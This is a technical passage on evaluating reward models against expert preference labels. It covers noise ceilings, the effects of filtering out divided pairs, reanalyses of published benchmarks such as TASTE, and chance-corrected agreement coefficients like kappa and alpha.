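Many benchmark builders remove the pairs that their annotators could not agree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a multimodal reward-model benchmark, removed 15% of its samples for this reason, in addition to 23% for vague or overly specific criteria. Such filtering makes sense if disagreement signals a faulty label, but it also changes what the benchmark measures.

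Suppose ten experts judge 100 pairs. They split nine to one on 60 clear pairs and six to four on 40 divided pairs. Model E matches the majority on all the clear pairs and half of the divided ones. Model F matches it on 57 of the clear pairs and all of the divided ones. The table gives average scores against individual experts before and after the evaluator drops the divided pairs.

| | All 100 pairs | 60 clear pairs |
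|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 66.7% | 80% |
| Best possible model | 78% | 90% |
| Model E | 74% | 90% |
| Model F | 75.6% | 86% |

Every score rises, although neither the models nor the experts have changed. Model E also overtakes model F and now looks perfect, because the filtered test no longer includes the pairs on which E was guessing. If users often ask questions that divide experts, the first column better predicts how the models will perform.

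Filtering can raise one score and lower the other. In the ten-pair example, keeping only the four unanimous pairs raises the model's average score against individual experts from 70% to 75% but lowers its score against the majority from 90% to 75%. The model's only error against the majority was on a unanimous pair, so it now counts for a quarter of the test instead of a tenth.

Filters can also make a test harder. *DeepResearch RewardBench* used AI judges' scores to decide which report in each pair was better, and excluded pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100. A model's accuracy on the remaining close pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on typical pairs.

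*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of unanimity in real data. Five people and a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.

| Human labels | Share of items | People matching the human majority | Model matching the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| Unanimous | 58% | 100% | 89% |
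| Most divided | 16% | 60% | 61% |

The model appears to equal people on the most divided items but trails them by 11 points on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels can create an illusion of human-level performance. The comparison on unanimous items is not quite fair either, because people necessarily score 100% on items where they all agreed.

Nakamura and colleagues avoid that problem by using two people's labels to sort the texts and a third person's as the reference. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the models matched the third person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't. Using the same labels to select texts and score the models therefore doesn't fully explain the drop.

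Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement, which shows how the model scores on divided pairs. That normally requires several labels per pair, but disagreement among AI models may be a cheaper way to do a first sort. In a small check by Nakamura and colleagues, subject specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the 13 language models disagreed least, and 60% where they disagreed most. The models' disagreement was thus a better guide than the gap between one reward model's two scores, which Zhang and colleagues found did little to identify divided pairs.

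## What is the highest score any model could reach?

The noise ceiling is generally higher when a model is scored against a panel's majority than against one expert at a time. Both ceilings follow from the preference share p, the proportion of qualified experts who would prefer answer X.

### The ceiling on one pair

Suppose 80% of experts would prefer X, so p = 0.8. Two experts drawn at random both choose X with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both choose Y with probability 0.2 × 0.2. Expert–expert agreement on the pair is therefore

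A = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Against one randomly drawn expert, a model does best with the more popular answer, so the single-expert ceiling is

max(p, 1 − p) = 0.80

Against the majority of K experts, the model also does best with the more popular answer, and it gets the point whenever more than half the panel chooses that answer too. Let m stand for max(p, 1 − p), and let K be odd. The chance that exactly j experts choose the more popular answer is C(K, j) × m^j × (1 − m)^(K − j), where C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick j experts out of K. The majority ceiling is the sum of these terms for every j above K/2. With five experts and p = 0.8, three, four or five of them must choose X:

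10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

A panel with an even number of experts can tie. If a coin toss breaks ties, a panel of two has the same ceiling as one expert, and a panel of four has the same ceiling as a panel of three.

| Preference share p | Agreement between two experts | Single-expert ceiling | Ceiling, majority of 3 | Ceiling, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
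| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every row between the first and last, expert–expert agreement is the lowest figure, because a randomly drawn expert sometimes chooses the less popular answer and the best possible model never does.

### From one pair to a whole test

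The ceiling for a test is the average of the ceilings for its pairs. Evaluators can't calculate it directly because they don't know p for each pair, but they can measure average agreement, which bounds the ceiling.

Let d be the margin between the two groups of experts, |2p − 1|. With an 80–20 split, d is 0.6. On any one pair,

single-expert ceiling = (1 + d) / 2

A = (1 + d²) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. Agreement therefore never exceeds the ceiling on any pair, so average agreement never exceeds the average ceiling.

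The upper limit comes from the fact that the average of some squares is at least the square of their average. The average of d² over the test is 2A − 1, so the average of d can be at most √(2A − 1). Putting that into the first formula completes the proof:

A ≤ single-expert ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is therefore at least as high as expert–expert agreement. The two are equal only if the experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The ceiling reaches its upper limit if the experts split by the same margin on every pair.

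Statisticians have known this inequality since the 1960s from work on nearest-neighbor classification, which gives a new item the label of the most similar labeled item. With unlimited data, that label behaves like a second expert's opinion, so the method is wrong as often as two experts disagree.

Scoring against the majority vote of three experts has a similar limit. The ceiling on one pair is 1/2 + (3d − d³)/4, and for a given A, the average ceiling over a test is again highest when d is the same on every pair.

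| Average agreement A | Single-expert ceiling | Ceiling, majority of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% | 60% to 81% |
| 70% | 70% to 82% | 70% to 91% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% | 80% to 96% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% | 90% to 99% |

In the ten-pair example, the experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and the model agreed with them 70%. If ten pairs were enough to measure A, the model's score would be within about two points of the highest expected score any model could reach.

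### A floor mistaken for a ceiling

Evaluators sometimes report expert–expert agreement as the ceiling itself. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write scoring criteria for each research question. A second language model rates a report on each criterion, and the weighted average is the report's score, so the two models together act as a reward model. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, supplied the preferences. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority preference became the label.

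Lv and colleagues report that two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and they call this rate "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. Their system matched the majority on 65.68% of the test pairs. They conclude that it closed most of the gap and that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining error.

With A at 71.4%, the inequality allows a single-expert ceiling as high as 83%. The ceiling would be 71.4% only if all qualified experts agreed on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 57%. But the test labels are majority votes of three experts, which raises the upper limit on the ceiling to 92%.

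A single estimate between these limits requires an assumption about how p varies from pair to pair. A convenient choice is the symmetric beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with one adjustable number, a. The chance that three experts are unanimous is then

1 − 3a / (2(2a + 1))

All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, which gives a = 0.643. The curve is U-shaped, with more pairs near unanimity than near an even split. The average margin under this distribution is Γ(a + ½) / (√π × Γ(a + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. It comes to 0.587. The average of d³ is 0.587 / (1 + a), or 0.357. The two ceilings are therefore

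against one expert: (1 + 0.587) / 2 = 0.79

against the majority of three: 1/2 + (3 × 0.587 − 0.357) / 4 = 0.85

On this estimate of 85%, about 15 of the system's 34 points of error are unavoidable, and a better model could remove the other 19. Guessing scores 50%, so the system has covered 45% of the distance from guessing to 85%, compared with 73% of the distance to the supposed bound of 71.4%.

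Under the same beta distribution, an expert from outside the panel would match the majority of three about 75% of the time, so 71.4% is not the score an expert would get on this test. The system matched the majority nine or ten points less often than such an expert would.

The 85% estimate depends on the beta curve, and the dataset can't show whether that curve is right. With three votes per pair, the unanimity and agreement rates both depend only on the average of d². A test on which every pair has p = 0.83 would produce the same rates as one that mixes unanimous pairs with evenly split ones, but the ceiling against the majority would be 92% for the first test and 71% for the second. Four or more votes per pair would help distinguish such cases.

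The two published rates are also slightly inconsistent. With each two-to-one split counting as one-third agreement, a unanimity rate of 57.8% implies agreement of 0.578 + 0.422/3, or 71.9%, not the published 71.4%. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, but it hardly affects the ceilings, because fitting the beta distribution to 71.4% also gives 79% and 85%.

Agreement also varied by topic. Lv and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, and found 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. They showed the two reports in random order, so chance agreement should be about 50%, and the kappas correspond to raw agreement of roughly 75% and 67%. The beta estimate of the majority ceiling is then 87% for law and 82% for the arts. A model that scored 80% on both topics would have more room to improve on law.

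### What ties do to the ceiling

All these formulas assume that each expert picks one of two answers. Lv and colleagues required a choice because experts in pilot studies often voted for a tie on borderline pairs. Without that option, experts who see no difference have to pick arbitrarily, which pulls p toward 0.5 and lowers both agreement and the ceiling.

Suppose 50% of experts prefer X, 10% prefer Y and 40% see no difference. The figures depend on what the evaluator does with the 40%:

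| Treatment of ties | Agreement between two experts | Highest score for a model that must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Experts must choose, and the undecided toss a coin | 58% | 70% |
| The evaluator drops the tie votes | 72% | 83% |
| "No difference" counts as a third answer | 42% | 50% |

Giving the model half a point for every tie vote has the same effect on its score as the coin toss.

If ties count as a third answer, the rate at which two experts agree may no longer be a lower bound on the highest score a model can reach. Suppose 60% of experts see no difference and the rest divide evenly between X and Y. Two experts then agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so it will favor X or Y and match only 20% of experts. The evaluator can restore the bound by replacing each tie, whether from an expert or the model, with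 a random choice between X and Y, or by letting the model declare a tie when its two scores are close.

Third answers could also explain the half-point discrepancy in the figures above. Unanimity of 57.8% and agreement of 71.4% would both be correct if the three experts gave three different answers on 1.4% of pairs, but the forced choice should have prevented that. Lv and colleagues also say they discarded pairs with no majority after a fourth vote. Three forced choices always produce a majority, so some votes may have been missing or not counted.

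### Upper and lower estimates from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the term "noise ceiling" for the same problem. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to test computer models of perception. Researchers record people's brain responses to a set of images, then make a table for each person of the distances between the responses to every pair of images. A model predicts such a table, and its score is its average correlation with the individual people's tables.

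Even a perfect model would score below 1, because recordings are noisy and people differ. Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the correlation that the unknown true model would be expected to reach. They estimate it in two ways:

- For the upper estimate, they average all the tables, including each person's own, and correlate the average with each person's table.
- For the lower estimate, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's.

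The upper estimate is too high because the average is fitted to the same data it predicts, so it contains part of each person's noise, which then correlates with itself. The lower estimate is too low because an average over a limited number of other people still contains their noise, which the true model would not. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) explains both estimates as scores of one overly flexible model that can produce any table. The upper estimate is its score on the data used to fit it, and the lower estimate is its score on a person left out of the fit. The true model's expected score lies between the two estimates.

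*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) shows how large the upward bias can be. Tan and Deng analyzed brain recordings from 61 people who looked at photographs of Berlin streets. Before a photograph appears, the recordings contain no shared response to it, so the ceiling should be zero. The lower estimate for that period was 0.000, but the upper one was 0.128, which is what pure noise produces with 61 people (1/√61). Tan and Deng therefore compare their models with the lower estimate alone, which makes the models look slightly better. The best model reached 51% of the lower estimate, but 46% of the maximum when they instead corrected for the measured unreliability of the recordings.

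With expert panels, the majority vote takes the place of the average table. The upper estimate is how often experts match the majority of their whole panel, own vote included. The lower estimate is the average leave-one-expert-out score, which is how often each expert matches the majority of the others. Both estimate the single-expert ceiling. The table gives their expected values for two kinds of pair, with coin tosses to settle evenly split votes:

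| Panel size | Lower and upper, p = 0.8 (true ceiling 80%) | Lower and upper, p = 0.5 (true ceiling 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% and 84% | 50% and 75% |
| 5 | 74% and 81% | 50% and 69% |
| 11 | 79% and 80% | 50% and 62% |

The true ceiling always lies between the expected values of the lower and upper estimates. A panel's majority choice matches at least as many of its votes as any other choice, so the upper estimate is at least as high as the score of a model that picks the profession's favorite. In the lower estimate, the other experts' majority sometimes picks the less popular answer by chance, which lowers the score.

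The bias is largest where experts disagree most. When the profession is evenly split on a pair, a panel of three experts will still have a majority of at least two to one, and the upper estimate is calculated as if a model could have predicted that chance majority.

With three experts per pair, the lower estimate is A and the upper estimate is (1 + A)/2. The limit from the inequality is never higher than the upper estimate, so it is the better one to use. In the data of Lv and colleagues, experts matched their own panel's majority on 86% of votes, but the single-expert ceiling from the inequality is at most 83%.

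Neuroscientists use the ceiling to decide whether to improve the model or the data. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model. If the model reaches a ceiling far below 1, they recommend better measurements, since researchers can't find the model's remaining faults with the existing data. For reward models, that means asking more experts about each pair or clarifying the prompts. But better measurement can't raise the single-expert ceiling where experts disagree because they want different things.

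A model can also reach the ceiling on one test and miss it on another. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) applied the method to human judgments instead of brain recordings. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked, and compared the results with six neural networks. On randomly chosen front-facing faces, the networks' scores did not differ significantly. On pairs chosen because the networks made conflicting predictions, the scores differed more, and the best networks fell further below the ceiling. An evaluator could likewise add pairs on which several reward models disagree.

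### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that every expert is equally likely to judge any given pair. The experts can still hold opposed views, like the two camps of psychiatrists in the earlier example. But the assumption fails if, say, one lawyer labels all the contract questions and another labels all the criminal ones. The labels then reflect those two lawyers' tastes, and p for the whole profession no longer predicts them. Lv and colleagues reduced this risk by rotating experts across questions.

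These estimates also assume that the experts judge independently. Suppose p = 0.8 on every pair and the second expert copies the first on one pair in five. Measured agreement rises from 68% to 74%, and the upper limit from the inequality rises from 80% to 85%, although no model can score above 80%. The majority ceiling is even more sensitive to copying. If a panel of five all follow one colleague, their majority vote is one person's opinion, and the ceiling is 80% instead of 94%.

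Features of the test that influence everyone can have the same effect as copying. Tan and Deng's street photographs came in two blocks, and they found that people's brain responses differed between the blocks for reasons unrelated to the images. A table that recorded only each photograph's block reached 78% of the lower estimate of the ceiling. Once they removed the difference between blocks, that estimate fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Agreement in an expert panel could be inflated in the same way if the experts all tended to favor the answer on the left and saw the answers in the same order.

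Finally, the formulas assume that the model isn't given the identity of the expert whose choice it is predicting and wasn't trained on the votes used to score it. A model trained on those votes could memorize them and score above the ceiling without learning anything general.

A personalized model can legitimately score above the ceiling. Lv and colleagues mention two recent systems, P-GenRM and P-Check, that adapt their scoring to the individual user. In the example of the two camps of psychiatrists, an ordinary model can score at most 70%, but a model that knows the judge's camp can score 100%. An ordinary model may gain some of this advantage by accident if one expert labels all the questions on a topic, because the prompt then reveals who the judge is.

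A personalized model has its own ceiling, which depends on how consistently each expert judges. The same inequality gives its upper limit if A is replaced by the rate at which experts repeat their own earlier choices. Experts who slip at random on 10% of pairs will repeat 82% of their choices, so the formula gives (1 + √0.64) / 2, or 90%. Even a model that knows an expert's taste perfectly can't predict the other 10%, because the slips are random.

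## What do the different ceilings come to on a real panel of designers?

Zhu and colleagues published enough detail about the votes in TASTE, their dataset of designers' preferences, to calculate each ceiling for a real panel. They report that a model trained on the designers' choices matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, 13 points below a ceiling of 74.1%. But their formula for that ceiling compares each designer's vote with a majority that includes that same vote. If that vote is excluded, the model is only about two points behind a typical designer, although both are well below the best possible score.

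### Ten designers and 4,320 pairs

Zhu and colleagues recruited ten professional graphic designers and divided them into two panels of five. One panel judged aesthetics: overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography. The other judged how well an image followed a written description: overall preference, color, spatial layout and whether the requested text appeared correctly.

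Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, for items such as posters, flyers and logos. Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each produced one design per prompt. For each prompt, every designer on the panel compared all six pairs of designs without knowing which generator made them, and had to pick a winner in each pair. This gave 480 pairs per criterion and 4,320 in total, each with five votes.

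| Vote | Share of pairs | Share if all five designers tossed coins |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The designers agreed more than chance would produce, but nearly half the pairs still split them as evenly as five votes can split. Five people cast ten pairs of votes. All ten match after a 5–0 vote, six match after a 4–1 vote and four match after a 3–2 vote. Expert–expert agreement (A) is therefore

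0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 0.576

A second published statistic, Kendall's tau, gives the same figure. Tau is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so A is (1 + tau)/2. Tau averages 0.152 over the nine criteria, which gives 57.6%. Agreement ranged from 55% on color harmony to 61% on whether the requested text appeared correctly. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues analyzed a survey in which people ranked types of sushi, and its tau implies 57% agreement.

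### What the models scored

Zhu and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf systems against the majority choice of five designers. Three of the systems score images, and the other six are vision-language models (language models that also accept images), which they asked to pick the better design. They then trained small neural networks on the designers' choices and tested them on validation data. The table shows the three image scorers, the best of the six vision-language models and two of the trained networks.

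| Model | Match with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% |
| PickScore-v1 | 52.2% |
| LAION-Aesthetic-V2 | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the best AI judge | 53.9% |
| Trained network that scores each image separately | 58.3% |
| Trained network that compares two images directly | 61.1% |

The last model isn't strictly a reward model, because it takes both designs as input and outputs a preference instead of a score for each. The network that scores images separately is a reward model in the usual sense.

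HPSv2.1 belongs to a family of reward models built for a different kind of image. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained the original HPSv2 on 645,090 choices by annotators with no special training in art. It scored 83.3% on their own test, but *Human Preference Score v2* lists logos and graphic design among the topics its prompts overlooked. A successor, *HPSv3* (2025), used annotators who had first matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. HPSv3 was not among the nine systems, so the TASTE results don't show whether that screening helps with design.

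The test also put the off-the-shelf scorers at a disadvantage. Designers read a full brief, but the scorers received only the paragraph on the design's purpose and audience. HPSv2.1 matched the majority on 53.1% of pairs when the question was whether the requested text appeared correctly, but it may never have received that text.

The AI judges did get the full brief, but their verdicts often depended on the order of the images. Zhu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and gave half a point when the order changed the verdict, which happened on 44% to 87% of pairs. That scoring pulls every judge's score toward 50%. The judges matched the majority on 55% to 66% of the remaining pairs, but those may have been easier.

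### The designer's own vote

Zhu and colleagues' 74.1% ceiling measures how often designers match the majority of all five, themselves included, because the formula divides the larger vote count by five. The paper instead describes it as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, which would be a leave-one-expert-out score.

The difference comes entirely from the 3–2 pairs. If we remove one of the three designers on the winning side, the other four are tied 2–2, and a tie scores half a point. If we remove one of the two on the losing side, the others vote 3–1 against that designer, who scores 0. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 0.3, while the published formula gives 0.6.

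| Vote | Share of pairs | Published formula | Own vote removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The 60.2% is recalculated from the published vote shares. The published formula gives 69% for five people tossing coins (see the previous section's table), so more than two-thirds of the gap between 50% and 74.1% would appear even if the designers had no shared taste.

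In Nili and colleagues' terms for brain recordings, 74.1% is the upper estimate of the single-expert ceiling and 60.2% is the lower. The same correction will matter for other small panels. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), for example, describes TasteBench, which also uses the majority vote of expert raters as its main reference label.

The 60.2% is an average over designers who differ. On all five criteria in the aesthetics panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer.

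### The best possible model

To estimate the ceilings, we can fit the symmetric beta distribution from the previous section. Its average squared margin, 1/(2a + 1), must equal 2A − 1, which is 0.152 here, so a is about 2.8. The fitted distribution predicts that 17.4% of votes are unanimous, 35.8% split 4–1 and 46.8% split 3–2, all within 0.3 percentage points of the real shares.

Under the curve, the averages of d, d³ and d⁵ are 0.323, 0.085 and 0.036, where d is the margin between the two groups of experts. The ceilings are then:

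| Reference label | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One designer | (1 + 0.323)/2 | 66% |
| Majority of four, ties worth half | 1/2 + (3 × 0.323 − 0.085)/4 | 72% |
| Majority of five | 1/2 + (15 × 0.323 − 10 × 0.085 + 3 × 0.036)/16 | 76% |

These estimates depend less on the beta curve than those for the research reports of Lv and colleagues, because with five votes per pair instead of three, the vote shares fix the average of d⁴ (0.050) as well as that of d². The lowest single-expert ceiling that fits both averages is 63%, for a test that mixes evenly split pairs with pairs on which 79% of designers agree. The highest is 69%, for a test with a few unanimous pairs and splits of about 67–33 on the rest. For the majority of five, the ceiling ranges from 70% to 81%.

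The published 74.1% is therefore too high to be the single-expert ceiling. It happens to be close to the majority-of-five ceiling, which is the relevant limit for a model's score of 61.1%. Under the beta curve, a sixth designer would match the majority of the original five only about 61% of the time, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong by a wide margin when they write that a model scoring 74.1% would have matched an average annotator.

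Zhu and colleagues propose a second ceiling of 76.7%, which assumes that a perfect model is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on the rest:

0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.466 = 0.767

This is close to the beta estimate of 76%, but partly by luck. Some decisive votes go against the profession's preference by chance, and a 3–2 vote still carries a little information about that preference. Under the beta curve, the best possible model would score about 95% on the 5–0 pairs, 83% on the 4–1 pairs and 63% on the 3–2 pairs. The published formula sets the ceiling too high for the first two groups and too low for the last, and the errors nearly cancel.

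### Scoring the trained model on the designers' terms

The published accuracies for each kind of vote are enough to score the trained model as if it were a designer. On a 4–1 pair, the model matches four of the five designers if it picks the majority's choice and one if it doesn't. Its accuracy on these pairs is 60.0%, so its expected score against one designer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56.0%. On a 3–2 pair, removing one designer leaves a tie three times out of five. A tie counts as half, and the model's accuracy on these pairs is 60.2%, so its expected score against the majority of the other four is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.602, or 54.1%.

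| Vote | Share of pairs | Against all five (published) | Against four (calculated) | Against one (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60.2% | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Weighted average | | 61.0% | 58.2% | 55.8% |

The calculation assumes that the validation data had the same mix of votes as the full dataset. The weighted average in the first column is within 0.1 points of the published 61.1%, so the assumption seems reasonable.

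| Reference label | Trained model | A designer | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer | 55.8% | 57.6% | 66% |
| Majority of four | 58.2% | 60.2% | 72% |
| Majority of five | 61.1% | 61% (a sixth designer) | 76% |

Only the 61.1% is a published figure. The reported gap of 13 points shrinks to about two when the model and the designer are scored against the same four people, or against one person. It almost disappears when they are scored against the majority of five. HPSv2.1 would still be about seven points behind a sixth designer, so disagreement among the designers doesn't fully explain its low score.

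A model that performs nearly as well as a designer still has plenty of room to improve. It is 10 points below the ceiling when scored against one designer, and about 15 points below the corresponding ceiling when scored against the majority of five.

### Where the remaining gap lies

Zhu and colleagues compared the model with designers separately for each vote split. The model trailed designers by 35 points on 5–0 pairs, by 20 on 4–1 pairs and by nothing on 3–2 pairs, and they concluded that it was already as accurate as a randomly chosen annotator on the 3–2 pairs. But this comparison has the same flaw as Elangovan and colleagues', because designers score 100% on unanimous pairs by definition.

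A fairer method, similar to that of Nakamura and colleagues, sorts the pairs by how the other four designers voted. The published figures allow this too:

| Vote of the other four | Share of comparisons | Fifth designer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 24.5% | 70.6% | 63.7% |
| 3–1 | 47.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| 2–2 | 28.0% | 50% | 50% |

The model therefore falls seven points short where the other four designers agree and less than one point short where they split 3–1. The first group accounts for most of the two-point gap, and better training would probably help most there.

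The choice of reference label also changes how much comparing images directly appears to help. Against the majority of five, it raised the score by 2.8 points, from 58.3% to 61.1%. Against one designer, the network that scores images separately gets 55.0% by the same calculation, so the gain is only 0.8 points. Most of the improvement was on 3–2 pairs, where siding with the majority means agreeing with three designers instead of two. On unanimous pairs, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.3%.

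Oddly, the trained model beats guessing by 10 points on both 3–2 and 4–1 pairs, although the best possible model would do so by 13 points on 3–2 pairs and 33 points on 4–1 pairs. Chance variation in the validation data could explain this. Or the model may have learned the habits of these particular designers, since the same five people judged every pair on a criterion, in which case its score on the 3–2 pairs would probably fall with a new panel. The 61.1% may also be slightly high because it is the best validation result among several designs that Zhu and colleagues tried. The score against one designer is less affected by chance variation and learned habits because the 3–2 pairs have much less influence on it.

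## Does correcting for chance agreement change the verdict?

The designers in TASTE agreed with each other on 57.6% of pairs, but two people choosing at random would have agreed on 50%. When experts choose between two answers shown in random order, correcting for chance with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa rescales every score but doesn't change the ranking of models. The correction can change the ranking when the evaluator labels choices by some feature of the answers, allows ties or asks for pass/fail verdicts.

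### Four models of guessing

The common coefficients share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Suppose two judges label each item X or Y. They choose X at rates q₁ and q₂, and q is the average of those rates.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Number of experts | Missing labels | Graded answers |
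|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) | Two | No | With added weights |
| Fleiss's kappa | q² + (1 − q)² | Any | Not in its original form | With added weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Same as Fleiss's, with a small-sample correction | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2q(1 − q) | Any | Yes | In a weighted version, AC2 |

To estimate chance agreement, Cohen's kappa assumes that two judges guess on every item, each picking labels at their own rates, while Fleiss's kappa assumes that all judges share the same rates. Fleiss's kappa works for a whole panel because it measures observed agreement as the share of expert pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items.

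*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two labels on the same item, and expected disagreement is the same average for labels drawn from the whole dataset. If the labels are only names, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. On a rating scale, a 2 is closer to a 3 than to a 5. In one example, four observers sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5, with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as quantities.

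Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, bases AC1 on the assumption that judges guess only when they can't decide, and then by tossing a fair coin. If at least one of two judges guesses, they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often at least one guesses, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels as 4q(1 − q). It is 1 when X and Y are equally common and close to 0 when nearly every label is X. AC1's chance agreement is half this estimate.

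In the ten-pair example, the model chose X on six pairs, expert 1 chose X on four, and they agreed on eight. Cohen's kappa and alpha are both 0.62, while Fleiss's kappa and AC1 are both 0.60. The coefficients are also close for Krippendorff's four-observer data, where Gwet (2015) calculated values between 0.74 and 0.78 in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*. The coefficients differ widely only when some labels are much more common than others.

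### Choices labeled left and right

Evaluators usually shuffle the two answers, so an expert who ignores position will choose the left one about half the time. If at least one of two judges ignores position, chance agreement in Cohen's formula is 50%, however strongly the other judge leans left. Kappa then depends only on the raw agreement A:

kappa = (A − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2A − 1

Fleiss's kappa and AC1 give the same result when the panel chooses left and right equally often overall, and alpha is almost identical in a large test. The designers studied by Peng and colleagues agreed on 62.4% of pairs, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25, the same as the published alpha.

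Kappa therefore ranks models exactly as raw agreement does. Scores of 70% and 75% become 0.40 and 0.50, so the gap looks twice as wide, but the margin of error doubles too. In a small test, luck may leave the left and right choices slightly unbalanced, which could reorder two nearly tied models. An evaluator can prevent this by counting every judgment twice, once with left and right swapped.

Real labels can be more lopsided. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, individual experts chose the painting labeled A in 53% to 70% of comparisons. Better paintings may have appeared in that position more often, or the experts may have leaned toward it. The formula 2A − 1 doesn't hold in either case.

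### Choices labeled longer and shorter

Suppose two experts each pick the longer answer on 90% of pairs, and their exceptions are unrelated. They both pick the longer answer on 81% of pairs and both pick the shorter one on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

If the evaluator labels the choices "left" and "right", kappa is 2 × 0.82 − 1, or 0.64. If the evaluator labels the same experts' same choices "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement is 82%, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

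Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.64 measures everything the experts have in common, including their preference for length, while the 0 means they have nothing in common beyond that preference. The experts weren't necessarily guessing, because longer answers may be more complete and a good expert may prefer them for that reason.

The choice of labels matters for a reward model that has learned crowd workers' preference for longer answers. The invented example below compares three models with an expert who prefers the longer answer on 70% of pairs.

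| Model | Picks the longer answer | Agreement with expert | Kappa, left/right | Kappa, longer/shorter | Agreement where the expert chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 70% | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| Trained on crowd workers | 90% | 72% | 0.44 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Trained on experts | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 50% |

The crowd-trained model leads on raw agreement and on left/right kappa. It falls behind the expert-trained model on longer/shorter kappa, because that correction removes most of what it gained by favoring length. The last column measures this bias directly, with no assumption about guessing. When the expert preferred the shorter answer, the crowd-trained model chose the longer one four times out of five. A developer who used it to train a chatbot would reward length in cases where the expert considered it a fault.

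### Ties as a third answer

If experts can declare a tie, there are three labels, and kappa depends on how often each judge uses them. Suppose an expert calls 40% of pairs a tie and divides the rest evenly between left and right. A reward model never declares a tie, but it sides with the expert on every pair where the expert has a preference. The same judgments can produce very different scores:

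| Treatment of ties | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop them, then calculate kappa | 1.00 |
| Third label, Cohen's kappa | 0.43 |
| Third label, alpha | 0.38 |
| Midpoint between left and right, alpha | 0.75 |

In the last row, a model's choice of either answer against a tie carries a quarter of the penalty for choosing the opposite answer. This seems reasonable when the model can't declare a tie.

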